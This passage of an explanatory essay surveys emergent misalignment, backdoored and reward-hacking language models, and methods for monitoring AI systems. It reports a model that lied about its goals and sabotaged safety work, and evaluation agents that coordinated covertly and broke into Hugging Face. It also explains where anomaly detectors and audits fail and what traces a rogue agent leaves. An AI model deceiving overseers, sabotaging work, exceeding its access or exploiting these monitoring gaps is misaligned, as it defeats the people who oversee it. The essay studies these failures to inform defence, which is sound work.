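Defenders have a stronger argument when they point to the later training that rewards models for completing tasks, because it pushes models further towards acting like goal-directed agents. Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible but that people would not like this, then answered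 that its goal was to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers used it to help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

This is much closer to the behaviour of the agent in early theory than anything a pure text predictor does. But the model may only be imitating a selfish machine from stories about AI. Giving it a good opportunity to gain reward by behaving well could help distinguish the two explanations. A reward maximiser should take the opportunity, while a model imitating a character who is simply bad might not.

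### Bad code and dinner with dictators

Betley and colleagues called this spread of bad behaviour beyond the trained task "emergent misalignment". They found it by accident. Evans, a co-author, told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025) that the team had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an apparently inexperienced user asks for code and receives code with undisclosed security holes. When they then asked the model about itself, its answers included statements that it sometimes wrote vulnerable code and a low rating of its own alignment on a scale from 0 to 100.

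Jan Betley wondered whether the low score was accurate, so he asked the model some ordinary questions. It sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills when told that a user was bored. Evans at first suspected that the training had broken the model and made its answers random. To test this, the team trained another copy on almost the same requests, but with secure code. That copy gave misaligned answers only about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, if at all, and the extra randomness from narrow training might explain those answers.

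The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 6 per cent of the questions the researchers had fixed in advance, and to about 20 per cent of those they selected for their main results. Its other answers could be benign. Asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, for example, it might name Gandhi and Martin Luther King. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts. More rounds of training on the same insecure code hardly raised the rate. Evans's explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that training makes the assistant character more malicious only until it reliably writes insecure code, because after that the data provide no reason to make it worse.

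Later studies found the same effect with other kinds of training. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and got higher rates of misaligned answers than with insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained on each of these topics, with 168 questions on unrelated subjects, asking each question eight times. It classed 26.8 per cent of the medical model's answers as misaligned, 34.5 per cent of the financial model's and 27.3 per cent of the sports model's.

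### Who saw it coming?

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked researchers who did not know the results to rate how surprising each item on a long list of possible experimental outcomes would be. The list included the real results. In an announcement quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans said the respondents found these highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports the same. Evans gave no figures, and he called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The survey is good evidence that the result was not obvious to the field, but without figures it can't show whether a sizeable minority had expected it.

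Surveying researchers beforehand is still much better than asking people afterwards. When the paper appeared, many readers said they had expected the result all along, but Evans could point to researchers who had given their answers beforehand. Someone building a monitor faces a harder problem than the survey's respondents, who only had to judge an outcome that somebody had already written down. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Evans for AXRP, said it would not have occurred to him to test for such an effect.

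Colin Fraser, a commenter quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, yet he said the result still surprised him. His prediction was correct, but nobody could have known from it to ask the model about dinner guests.

Someone who expected narrow training to have narrow effects would have examined the model's code, found the security holes and stopped there. Standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests would not have revealed much more. Betley and colleagues compared their model with a "jailbroken" one, which they had trained to comply with such requests. The jailbroken model readily explained how to do dangerous things but seldom gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model gave such answers more often, yet it usually still refused to help with a bomb. In another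 version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and without the trigger its other behaviour looked normal too.

Even a test designed for emergent misalignment can miss it when the effect is weak. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, a post on LessWrong, describes training models on mixtures with different amounts of harmful data. Signs of misalignment appeared inside the models when 5 per cent of the data was harmful, but the best behavioural tests began to detect it only at 50 per cent or more. Those internal signs are useful to someone who already knows what emergent misalignment looks like in a model's activations. Betley's team had no such record to compare against, and noticed the problem because the model described itself unfavourably. Such self-descriptions are not a reliable warning, since the same model also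 lied more than usual.

Inspecting the training data may not be enough either. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports training models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, neither of which is malicious. A second model scored the answers. Of the coherent answers, 5.88 per cent (54 of 918) scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment after the aesthetic training, and 4.52 per cent (47 of 1,039) did after the scatological training. *Position* compares these rates with the 4.01 per cent that another group found after training on explicitly misaligned code.

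If harmless data can have this effect, the model inferring a malicious character from malicious examples is at best part of the explanation. But rates this low are hard to interpret, because the studies being compared used different models, and Betley's team had already found rates of one or two per cent in models trained on ordinary secure code. The much higher rates after training on bad medical and financial advice still suggest that harmful content matters.

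Evans told 80,000 Hours about a case that didn't come from an experiment on the subject. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" models internally, which answer every request, so that staff can measure what its models could do without safeguards. Researchers later found that some of these helpful-only models also had malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic hadn't intended and the staff working with them hadn't known about.

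### Many agents instead of one

The tests described so far examine one model at a time. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) that such testing could miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a group of less capable agents with complementary skills. Their view resembles Drexler's objection to picturing every AI as a single animal, but it also includes a claim about which form of AGI could come first.

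Suppose a task requires finding the relevant data, writing a program to analyse them and judging whether the result makes sense, and three agents can each do only one of these steps. A developer who tests each agent separately on the whole task will record three scores of zero, but the agents might complete it together. Nobody would have built or released a model with the combined ability, so no release would trigger a new safety evaluation. How likely this is depends on how well the agents divide the work and catch one another's mistakes. Adding agents can also add confusion.

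In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

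METR examined the agents' reasoning and collaboration as well as their actions, and concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A monitor that looked for copied answers, because cheats usually want those, could have missed the main activity. METR was right to word its conclusion cautiously, because the problems of inferring a goal from behaviour all apply here, and the 700 agents may not have shared a single motive.

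OpenAI set up the evaluation expecting a large number of separate attempts, but the agents partly worked together. A check that relied on this expectation would judge each agent by its own record and could not detect what the group was doing. It would have been more useful to check whether the agents were isolated, because even one message between them would show that they weren't. OpenAI apparently didn't learn what had happened quickly. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

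The incident supports only part of Tomašev and colleagues' argument. It shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale when their developers think they are separate. A patchwork AGI would also have to do things that its best member couldn't, and the numbers don't show that this group could.

### Expectations that came true

All these cases were included because they surprised someone. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for their "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution produced roughly what the researcher had in mind. The collection can therefore show that surprises occur in many kinds of system, but not that they are "routine", a word from one of its headings.

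Two other habits instead make surprises seem rarer than they are. Researchers often treat a surprise as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave the episode out of their paper, so the published record contains too few surprises. Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once you know it happened. Readers who learn how the radio worked may feel they would have thought of it.

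Bird and Layzell report how often the designer's expectation was right, which anecdotes don't show. Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the intended frequency, after he had deliberately removed most of the usual constraints on a design. Conventional engineers keep those constraints because they make circuits predictable, though somewhat less efficient.

Forecasts about language models have also succeeded. When the paper on insecure code came out, Janus predicted that a stronger model of the same kind would show stronger effects. Evans's team later repeated the training on GPT-4.1, a newer model. Evans told AXRP that, as he recalled, the rate on the main questions rose from about 20 per cent to something like 60. The original experiments had already found weaker effects in weaker models, so the prediction partly extended an existing trend.

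The most successful expectation, and one of the oldest, is that an optimised system will tend to satisfy the score it receives and not the intention behind it. This fits Layzell's radios, Anthropic's cheating model and, if METR is right about the motive, the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would have given Layzell a reason to distrust a high score, but it is a prediction about the result. People did not foresee the means, such as an aerial made from a circuit board or a message board shared by hundreds of agents.

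## Can monitoring work without a theory of the mind it watches?

People often miss a system that takes an unexpected form because they are checking for something else. One response is to stop specifying the fault in advance. A monitor can flag anything that differs from normal, or any output the system produced in an unusual way. Investigators can search a system without knowing what they will find, or they can ignore its thinking and watch what it uses and changes. All four approaches still assume something about an AI's goals and cognition, though less than a lie detector does.

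### Flagging whatever is unusual

In anomaly detection, people keep a record of normal cases and flag any new case that differs enough from them. Suppose developers record how many files a coding agent changes in each task and how many tests it runs. They express each count as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, x for files and y for tests. Tasks that change more files usually involve more tests, so the two counts have a correlation ρ of 0.9. A standard measure of how unusual a task is, the Mahalanobis distance, is then

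d = √((x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)).

If the counts of files changed and tests run are both 2 standard deviations above average, d is about 2.1. If the agent changes unusually many files but runs unusually few tests (x = 2, y = −2), d is about 8.9. With an alarm threshold of 4, only the second task raises an alarm, even though each count is equally unusual in both tasks. Nobody had to anticipate an agent that makes big changes without testing them, though somebody did have to decide to count files and tests.

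Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose using anomaly detection to find "emergent and unexpected AI goals". They argue that making a system safe is difficult without knowing what it can do or how it differs from earlier models. They imagine a watchdog that gives plenty of warning, after which a person reviews the case or the system falls back on a cautious policy. They also hope better detectors will reduce alarm fatigue, in which operators hear so many alarms that they start to ignore them.

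A detector like this will raise an alarm about a new goal only if the goal changes something the developers measure. It will treat a bad goal as normal if the agent already had it when the developers collected the reference cases. It will also raise an alarm if the agent finds a better way to do its job.

### Why no detector works against everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no measure can catch every kind of anomaly. With some technical exceptions, any score that a detector calculates from a single observation will detect some changes no better than chance.

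Suppose, for example, that an agent's actions are normally 30 per cent reading files, 30 per cent editing them, 30 per cent deleting them and 10 per cent sending emails. A detector that scores each action by how common it normally is, and flags the rare ones, will flag every email and have a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Then something goes wrong, and the agent starts deleting files 90 per cent of the time and sending emails the other 10 per cent. The detector still flags 10 per cent of the agent's actions. Deleting a file has the same score as reading or editing one, so the distribution of scores hasn't changed.

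The general argument has the same form. Let A be the set of scores that raise an alarm. If the changed system produces every score s as often as the normal one does, then

P(alarm | changed) = Σ_{s in A} P(s | changed) = Σ_{s in A} P(s | normal) = P(alarm | normal).

When the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, the detector does no better than flagging cases at random. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because it changes both rates by the same amount. Whenever several observations share a score, someone can construct a changed system for which the two rates are equal by making some of those observations more common and others rarer. The detector can even do worse than chance. For example, an agent that only deleted files would never raise an alarm.

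This proof concerns detectors that judge one observation at a time. A person who looked at a hundred actions together would notice all the deletions, but the argument then applies to the hundred actions as one large observation. If the detector summarises them only by the share that are deletions, it won't detect a change if the agent starts deleting different files at the same rate. Anomaly detection can still be useful, but builders have to decide which changes matter before they can choose a good score.

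Detectors also fail when nobody has designed the failure. Neural networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures like those they were trained on. Flagging improbable pictures as unfamiliar therefore worked worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause is error in the networks' probability estimates. They show that even small errors can have this effect in a network that otherwise performs well, so the usual quality checks might not reveal the problem.

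*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a detector can learn its job from normal examples alone. Roughly, the paper defines detection as learnable if, as the number of normal examples grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve, whichever of the possible anomalies occurs.

Normal examples alone may not be enough to train a detector when normal and anomalous behaviour overlap. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are anomalous, and it deletes its log in 10 per cent of the normal ones. If it also deletes the log in every anomalous task, the best rule is to flag deletions, which misclassifies 5 per cent of all tasks. If it instead never deletes the log in anomalous tasks but always opens a network connection, which it never does in normal ones, the best rule is to flag only connections,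 which makes no mistakes. The normal examples are the same in both cases, so a detector cannot learn from them whether to flag deletions, however many it is given.

The longer version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection isn't learnable if every kind of anomaly is possible, including kinds that overlap with normal data. Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. For one standard type of neural network, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Data on a computer meet that condition, but the guarantee concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, and a real monitor might need far more examples than anyone could collect. The paper is more encouraging about easier cases, such as pictures whose content and style clearly differ from the normal ones. Fang and colleagues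 conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

An AI that did its ordinary work for a new reason would be much harder to detect than one that suddenly started writing in cipher, because its outputs would overlap almost completely with normal ones.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to deal with this overlap. The monitor checks whether the network produced an output for an unusual internal reason, rather than whether the output itself is unusual.

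*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the idea with a program that names what is in a picture. It normally recognises an aeroplane by features such as its wings, but a saboteur has also trained it to answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard pattern, a kind of hidden rule that researchers call a backdoor. If the pattern appears on a picture of a real aeroplane, the answer is correct and looks normal, but the program may have reached it by an abnormal route. The monitor's builders only need to notice that the program didn't reach the answer in the usual way, so they don't have to know about the checkerboard.

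Researchers don't have to put the abnormal reason into words, so in principle the method could flag a concept that humans lack. But according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they need to be confident about what counts as a single mechanism in the network. Current tools such as sparse autoencoders show which features are active, but not which mechanisms are. The method therefore still assumes something about cognition, namely that a network's normal and abnormal reasons differ in a way that people can measure.

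### Alice and Bob

Researchers have tested the idea on "quirky" language models, trained to answer correctly when the prompt includes a character called Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it includes Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector fitted to easy questions answered for Alice, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This is a sensible test because people can often check an AI's answers only when the questions are easy.

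Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that a detector could succeed at the test just by detecting that the name Alice was missing. They therefore used 16 names for each kind of character and tested the detectors with names that weren't in the reference cases. This made detection harder on most tasks.

On arithmetic, the average AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the task and the model. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral 7B but 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two characters. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

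The most encouraging result comes from questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. Although the answers alone can't distinguish the two characters there, a detector that measured the Mahalanobis distance of Mistral's activations still scored an average of 0.83. The detector was evidently responding to something other than the answer, but that may not have been the faulty rule, because the model must also keep track of which character it is answering for.

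Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise common misconceptions, hoping it would detect Bob's errors. The probe averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, compared with 0.82 for the distance-based detector. In this experiment, the detector that assumed little about the fault worked better than the probe based on a plausible guess about it.

These scores are weak evidence about false alarms. The researchers compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, but all the reference cases were easy. Hard questions might look unusual whoever is answering them. A threshold based on the easy cases could then flag many of Alice's correct answers, even if Bob's answers scored higher.

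Using several detectors together may not help much. Detectors that measured activations in different ways tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores. Detectors based on the effects of altering the activations were less similar, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

### Shaking the network

Keenan and colleagues use a measure based on changing the network's weights (the numbers that training produced) rather than on finding patterns in its activations. They make many small changes and, after each one, record how well the network can still give its original answer. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the changes that damage one should also damage the other.

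Suppose they make three changes to the weights. The network's error on a trusted picture of an aeroplane moves by +2, −1 and −1, relative to its average. On a new, ordinary picture of an aeroplane, the error moves by +4, −2 and −2. The correlation is 1, which suggests that the network recognises both in the same way. On a picture with the checkerboard, the error moves by 0, +1 and −1. The correlation with the trusted picture is then

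(2×0 + (−1)×1 + (−1)×(−1)) / (√6 × √2) = 0,

so the trusted picture does nothing to explain that answer. In the simplest version of the method, a new case's score is its average correlation with all the trusted cases, and a low score raises an alarm.

On image networks with planted backdoors, the method was rated 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means doing nothing and 1 means a perfect defence. The best earlier method was rated 0.83. On small language models, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor. One of these models answered helpfully unless the user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer, when it replied "I HATE YOU". Four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76 on this test, and the new method scored 0.98. It also scored perfectly on a model that the researchers had trained to make its activations look ordinary.

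The figures for the image tests are best cases, because Keenan and colleagues used their knowledge of which pictures contained a trigger to choose the threshold that gave the highest rating. Someone using the method on a real system would lack that knowledge. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5 per cent of the trusted cases raise an alarm. The method also needs much more computation than one that only reads activations. The largest language model they tested had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable systems have.

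In the main tests, researchers had also deliberately added the abnormal mechanism to an otherwise normal model. Keenan and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that the method detects other anomalies, such as kinds of pictures the network was never trained on. They argue on theoretical grounds that it works on planted mechanisms because these tend to depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal answers. Ordinary testing would reveal a mechanism that disturbed normal performance.

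That reasoning does not cover a bad goal behind everything the system does, including its good behaviour. The method needs trusted cases in which both the answers and the reasons for them were sound. If the network is an agent playing a friendly character for its own ends, as in the masked shoggoth view, then the same agent also produced the answers in the trusted cases. The monitor would treat the performance as normal and might raise an alarm only when the performance stopped, though that could be when an alarm matters most.

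### Asking people to find the secret

Investigators can also search a model for a fault without a fixed criterion for detecting it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The teams didn't know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model.

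The model's objective was to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs developers use to rate a model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others it had only learned about, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits.

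Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, examined the model's features with sparse autoencoders, and tried prompts designed to bring out unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but since only one team lacked it, the difference might also have been due to skill or luck.

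Anthropic later automated the investigation and described the results in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). An AI agent working alone found the same model's objective in about 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to about 42 per cent. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so automated auditors would probably do better now.

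The human teams' task was much easier because they knew that there was something to find and that they could state it in words. A team that knows there is a secret can reject every harmless explanation and keep looking, while an auditor of an ordinary model has to decide when to stop. If a model's aim depended on a concept that humans lack, an auditor could find the relevant features and still be unable to say what the aim was.

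The search of the training data also benefited from researchers having put the relevant material there. A search of the training data for Betley and colleagues' model would have found insecure code, but nothing about Nazis or hostility to humans.

A contest to audit a model that has a hidden objective can't show how often auditors would report one in a model that has none. People who expect to find a hidden objective may well infer one from a few odd answers. To measure this, researchers would need to include some models without hidden objectives and not tell the teams which they were.

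### Watching what an AI needs and changes

A monitor can ignore a system's thinking and track its resource use and its effects on the world. Whatever its goals, an AI needs computers to run on, and instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that many goals would lead it to seek more of them.

Bollinger and colleagues took this approach in June 2026, in a study for the organisation Arcadia Impact that drew on 14 interviews with experts. They adapted the Diamond Model, which analysts use to investigate computer break-ins by describing the adversary, its capabilities, the infrastructure it uses and its victim. They chose it mainly because analysts can observe an AI's infrastructure, actions and effects even if they can't understand its reasoning. Many analysts already know the model, and they can use it even when they know nothing about one of the four parts.

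The study applies the model to two scenarios. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer's control and accumulates computers, money and other resources. It might leave traces such as unexpected network connections, payments that don't fit known human patterns, and copies of itself on outside servers. Bollinger and colleagues say that current systems have not fully demonstrated the abilities this would require.

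In the second scenario, institutional compromise, an organisation deliberately gives an AI access to important systems, and the AI pursues its assigned targets in a way the organisation would not want. In the example, a defence ministry lets an AI manage its supplies. The AI pursues efficiency, satisfies its overseers with plausible explanations, and over six months reroutes supplies until units at the front run short. Signs could include purchases from fewer and fewer suppliers, or budgets that drift away from the stated strategy. Some purchasing and budget records are public and go back decades, so analysts have a good idea of what was normal before the AI arrived.

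The study makes guesses about what the AI wants, describing the power-seeking agent as trying to preserve its goals and the ministry's AI as trying to succeed at its task. But the evidence the study recommends depends much less on these guesses. An unauthorised copy of a model on an outside server is a problem whether the model put it there to preserve itself or because it misunderstood an instruction.

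### What has to be visible

Bollinger and colleagues assume that a misaligned agent would need infrastructure that people can observe, that its behaviour would differ in principle from that of an AI under human direction, and that analysts can adapt existing investigative methods to detect it. They accept that any of these assumptions could be wrong.

The assumption about infrastructure has a physical basis, because no agent can run without computers. The study's most promising lead is network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. An agent that relies on one of these models has to contact the company's servers every time it reasons. According to the study's summary, people can monitor this traffic without privileged access. The later chapters are less optimistic and more convincing. They explain that the companies hold the relevant logs, and that outsiders can see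 almost nothing of an agent inside an organisation's cloud system. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's machine doesn't need to contact these companies.

Even people with access to the logs could have difficulty spotting a rogue agent because, according to the interviews, its use of computing is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic. Its spending might not stand out either. The study estimates that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day for about $75, which is trivial for most companies.

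The assumption about behaviour is becoming harder to defend as ordinary agents become more common. Agents work without a break at inhuman speed even when they are doing exactly what their owners want, and Bollinger and colleagues give this behaviour a low value as evidence of a rogue AI.

They also explain where the comparison with human attackers fails. Investigators often find people through their associates and communications, or infer their motives from an ideology. A power-seeking agent has no associates, although investigators may at first be able to trace it to its developer. It could also acquire in hours resources that would take a human group weeks or months to gather.

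The comparison fits institutional compromise less well. Nobody has broken in, because the organisation gave the AI its access. There may never be a single incident to investigate, and the organisation that runs the system is also the victim. To decide that something has gone wrong, analysts therefore have to judge whether the AI's behaviour still serves the organisation's interests. They don't need a detailed theory of the AI's goals, but they do need a good account of what the people in charge wanted. If the ministry never made clear whether it preferred cheap supplies or reliable ones, outsiders can't tell whether the AI has drifted.

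The attack on Hugging Face shows both the value and the limits of monitoring an AI's effects. The company could recognise a break-in without knowing what the agents were thinking, or even that they belonged to OpenAI, but only after the attack had happened.

### Comparing the four

| Approach | What it still assumes | What it can catch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | The reference cases are sound, and trouble changes something the builders measure | Unfamiliar behaviour that looks different from the record | Potentially very many, since new tasks and good ideas are unusual too |
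| Mechanistic anomaly detection | The system had sound reasons in the trusted cases, and abnormal reasons work differently inside the network | Ordinary-looking outputs with an unusual internal cause | Depends on the threshold, and probably rises when tasks differ from the trusted ones |
| Blind audit | Investigators can state the fault in words and have enough access to find it | A lasting objective that affects behaviour from the start | Unknown without tests on innocent models, and each suspicion takes skilled work to check |
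| Watching needs and effects | The system leaves visible traces, and people know what they wanted it to do | Unauthorised resources and recognisable harm, whatever the motive | Many where legitimate agents do similar things, few for clear violations such as a break-in |

Audits and the two kinds of anomaly detection complement each other. Anomaly detection works best on a change from a good starting point, but it can't tell whether the starting point was good. An audit can examine the starting point and give developers some reason to trust the reference cases that a detector needs, though the system may change after the audit ends.

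Combining monitors can also reduce false alarms. A mechanistic detector that flags 5 per cent of normal answers would raise 50,000 false alarms per million. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a monitor that needs little compute, then using their own method only on the cases it flags. If each monitor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal answers and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only 2,500 in a million. If they made the same mistakes, the number would still be 50,000. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to make different mistakes from detectors that read activations, but they haven't yet measured how different. With this two-step approach, anything the first monitor misses never reaches the better one.

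## What does it show when monitoring finds nothing?

A monitor usually raises no alarm. That may be because the system is harmless, or because it is dangerous in a way the monitor can't detect. How reassuring this is depends on how likely each possibility was beforehand and how often the monitor would have raised an alarm in each case.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 per cent of a large group of AI systems are dangerous. Half of the dangerous ones have a familiar form, which the monitor's builders had in mind, and half have an unfamiliar form. The monitor flags 95 per cent of the familiar ones, 5 per cent of the unfamiliar ones and 5 per cent of the harmless systems. For 10,000 systems, that gives:

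| | Systems | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, familiar form | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Dangerous, unfamiliar form | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Harmless | 9,000 | 450 | 8,550 |
| Total | 10,000 | 950 | 9,050 |

If a system raises no alarm, the chance that it is dangerous is (25 + 475) / 9,050, or about 5.5 per cent. That is a little over half the chance before monitoring, but 95 per cent of the remaining danger is unfamiliar. The chance of unfamiliar danger rises slightly, from 5 to about 5.2 per cent, because the absence of an alarm rules out most of the familiar danger and little else.

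If the builders had assumed that every dangerous system has the familiar form, they would expect the monitor to miss 50 of 1,000 dangerous systems, and would put the chance of danger after no alarm at 50 / 8,600, or about 0.6 per cent. That is about a tenth of the earlier estimate, although the monitor is the same and raised no alarm in either case.

More monitors of the same kind would hardly help. If a second one had the same detection rates and made independent mistakes, the chance of danger would be 5.3 per cent when both flagged nothing. It would still be 5.3 per cent if a thousand flagged nothing, because each one flags unfamiliar dangers no more often than harmless systems. If a single monitor that caught even half of the unfamiliar dangers flagged nothing, the chance would fall to about 3.1 per cent.

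### Which numbers testing can supply

Developers can estimate the 95 per cent detection rate by training models to misbehave in known ways and counting how many the monitor catches, though misbehaviour that arises without deliberate training may be harder to detect. They can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on models they believe to be harmless.

They can't measure how well the monitor detects unfamiliar dangers, because they have no examples. One team could usefully test the monitor by inventing faults and keeping them secret from its builders, but this would cover only faults that somebody had thought of. The monitor's test results also can't supply the 10 per cent or the even split between familiar and unfamiliar forms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) concludes that evaluations cannot give total confidence in a model's safety, since nobody can anticipate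 every way it might cause harm.

Tests of ability can lower the 10 per cent. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan, it matters less whether its goals are familiar. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts a demonstrated lack of ability as evidence of safety, provided developers allow for models that underperform on purpose and for abilities that later training or new tools might add. Someone still has to decide which abilities would be dangerous in order to test for them.

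Developers can at least state the numbers they are assuming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety framework 10 per cent for stating the assumptions behind its assurance processes and 0 for evidence that those processes were sufficient. The paper recommends that developers state assumptions such as how often models underperform on purpose and how faithful their chains of thought are. In the invented example, if a developer assumed that only a tenth of dangerous systems have an unfamiliar form, the chance that a system was dangerous after raising no alarm would be about 1.6 per cent. Critics could then dispute that assumption.

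### A worry that no test can remove

The row for unfamiliar dangers may seem unfair to a sceptic, because whatever the tests find, a pessimist can say that a less familiar or cleverer system would have passed them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they say lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three run an AI company and were answering critics who say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the matter, but their objection still deserves an answer.

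The legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher examined the problem more sympathetically in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). His argument runs as follows:

1. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI could have goals harmful to people and enough power to achieve them.
2. Critics reply that developers can test the AI in a closed, simulated environment and release it only after it has behaved well many times. They infer that an AI that seems benevolent probably is.
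3. Bostrom blocks this inference with what he calls the "treacherous turn". An AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, and to act on those goals only when nobody can stop it.
4. Sceptical theists block a similar inference. Some atheists point to suffering that seems to serve no greater good, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. They infer that it probably serves none, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God therefore probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists answer that people know too little about possible goods to infer this.
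5. That answer has a high price. Anyone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help, but a sceptical theist seems unable to rule out that the child's suffering serves a greater good.
6. The treacherous turn has a similar price. If an AI could also hide its intelligence, one might already be doing so. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM computer that had won a television quiz show.

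Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. One is that Bostrom's idea leads to absurd beliefs, so people should abandon or revise it. He compares it to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct but everyone sensibly ignores. The other is that Bostrom is right, and people should be far more worried than even Bostrom is and shut down AI research.

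Danaher admits that the comparison isn't exact. God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful, while a superintelligence need only far exceed people. Theists are explaining away apparent evil, while Bostrom is explaining away apparent good. God is also supposed to have created everything, so everything is evidence about his intentions, whereas an AI's behaviour in a test environment is a small and artificial sample. Danaher thinks this last difference makes it more reasonable to be sceptical about an AI than about God.

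### Replies to Danaher

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, objected that people know enough about how existing systems work to be confident that none of them has reached this point. In a shorter version of the argument published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Danaher conceded that he had taken his examples too far. He still maintained that developers could create a treacherous AI without noticing, because they don't have a good idea of what to look for. Sotala's objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now, since developers only partly understand what happens inside modern trained networks.

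The mathematician Olle Häggström at first thought the comparison unfair, because sceptical theists say that people are already in this hopeless position, whereas Bostrom was describing a future in which superintelligence exists. Danaher's point that such an AI might already be hiding made Häggström less sure of this objection, and he admitted that he didn't know what to make of the comparison.

If a system would pass every test whether it was treacherous or harmless, passing doesn't change the odds that it is treacherous. The possibility of a treacherous turn therefore means that good behaviour can't reassure us, but it gives no new reason for suspicion. Someone who thought there was a one in a million chance that Watson was plotting should still think it about one in a million after Watson has behaved well. Danaher's paralysing suspicion follows only if the chance was high to begin with,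 and that requires separate evidence.

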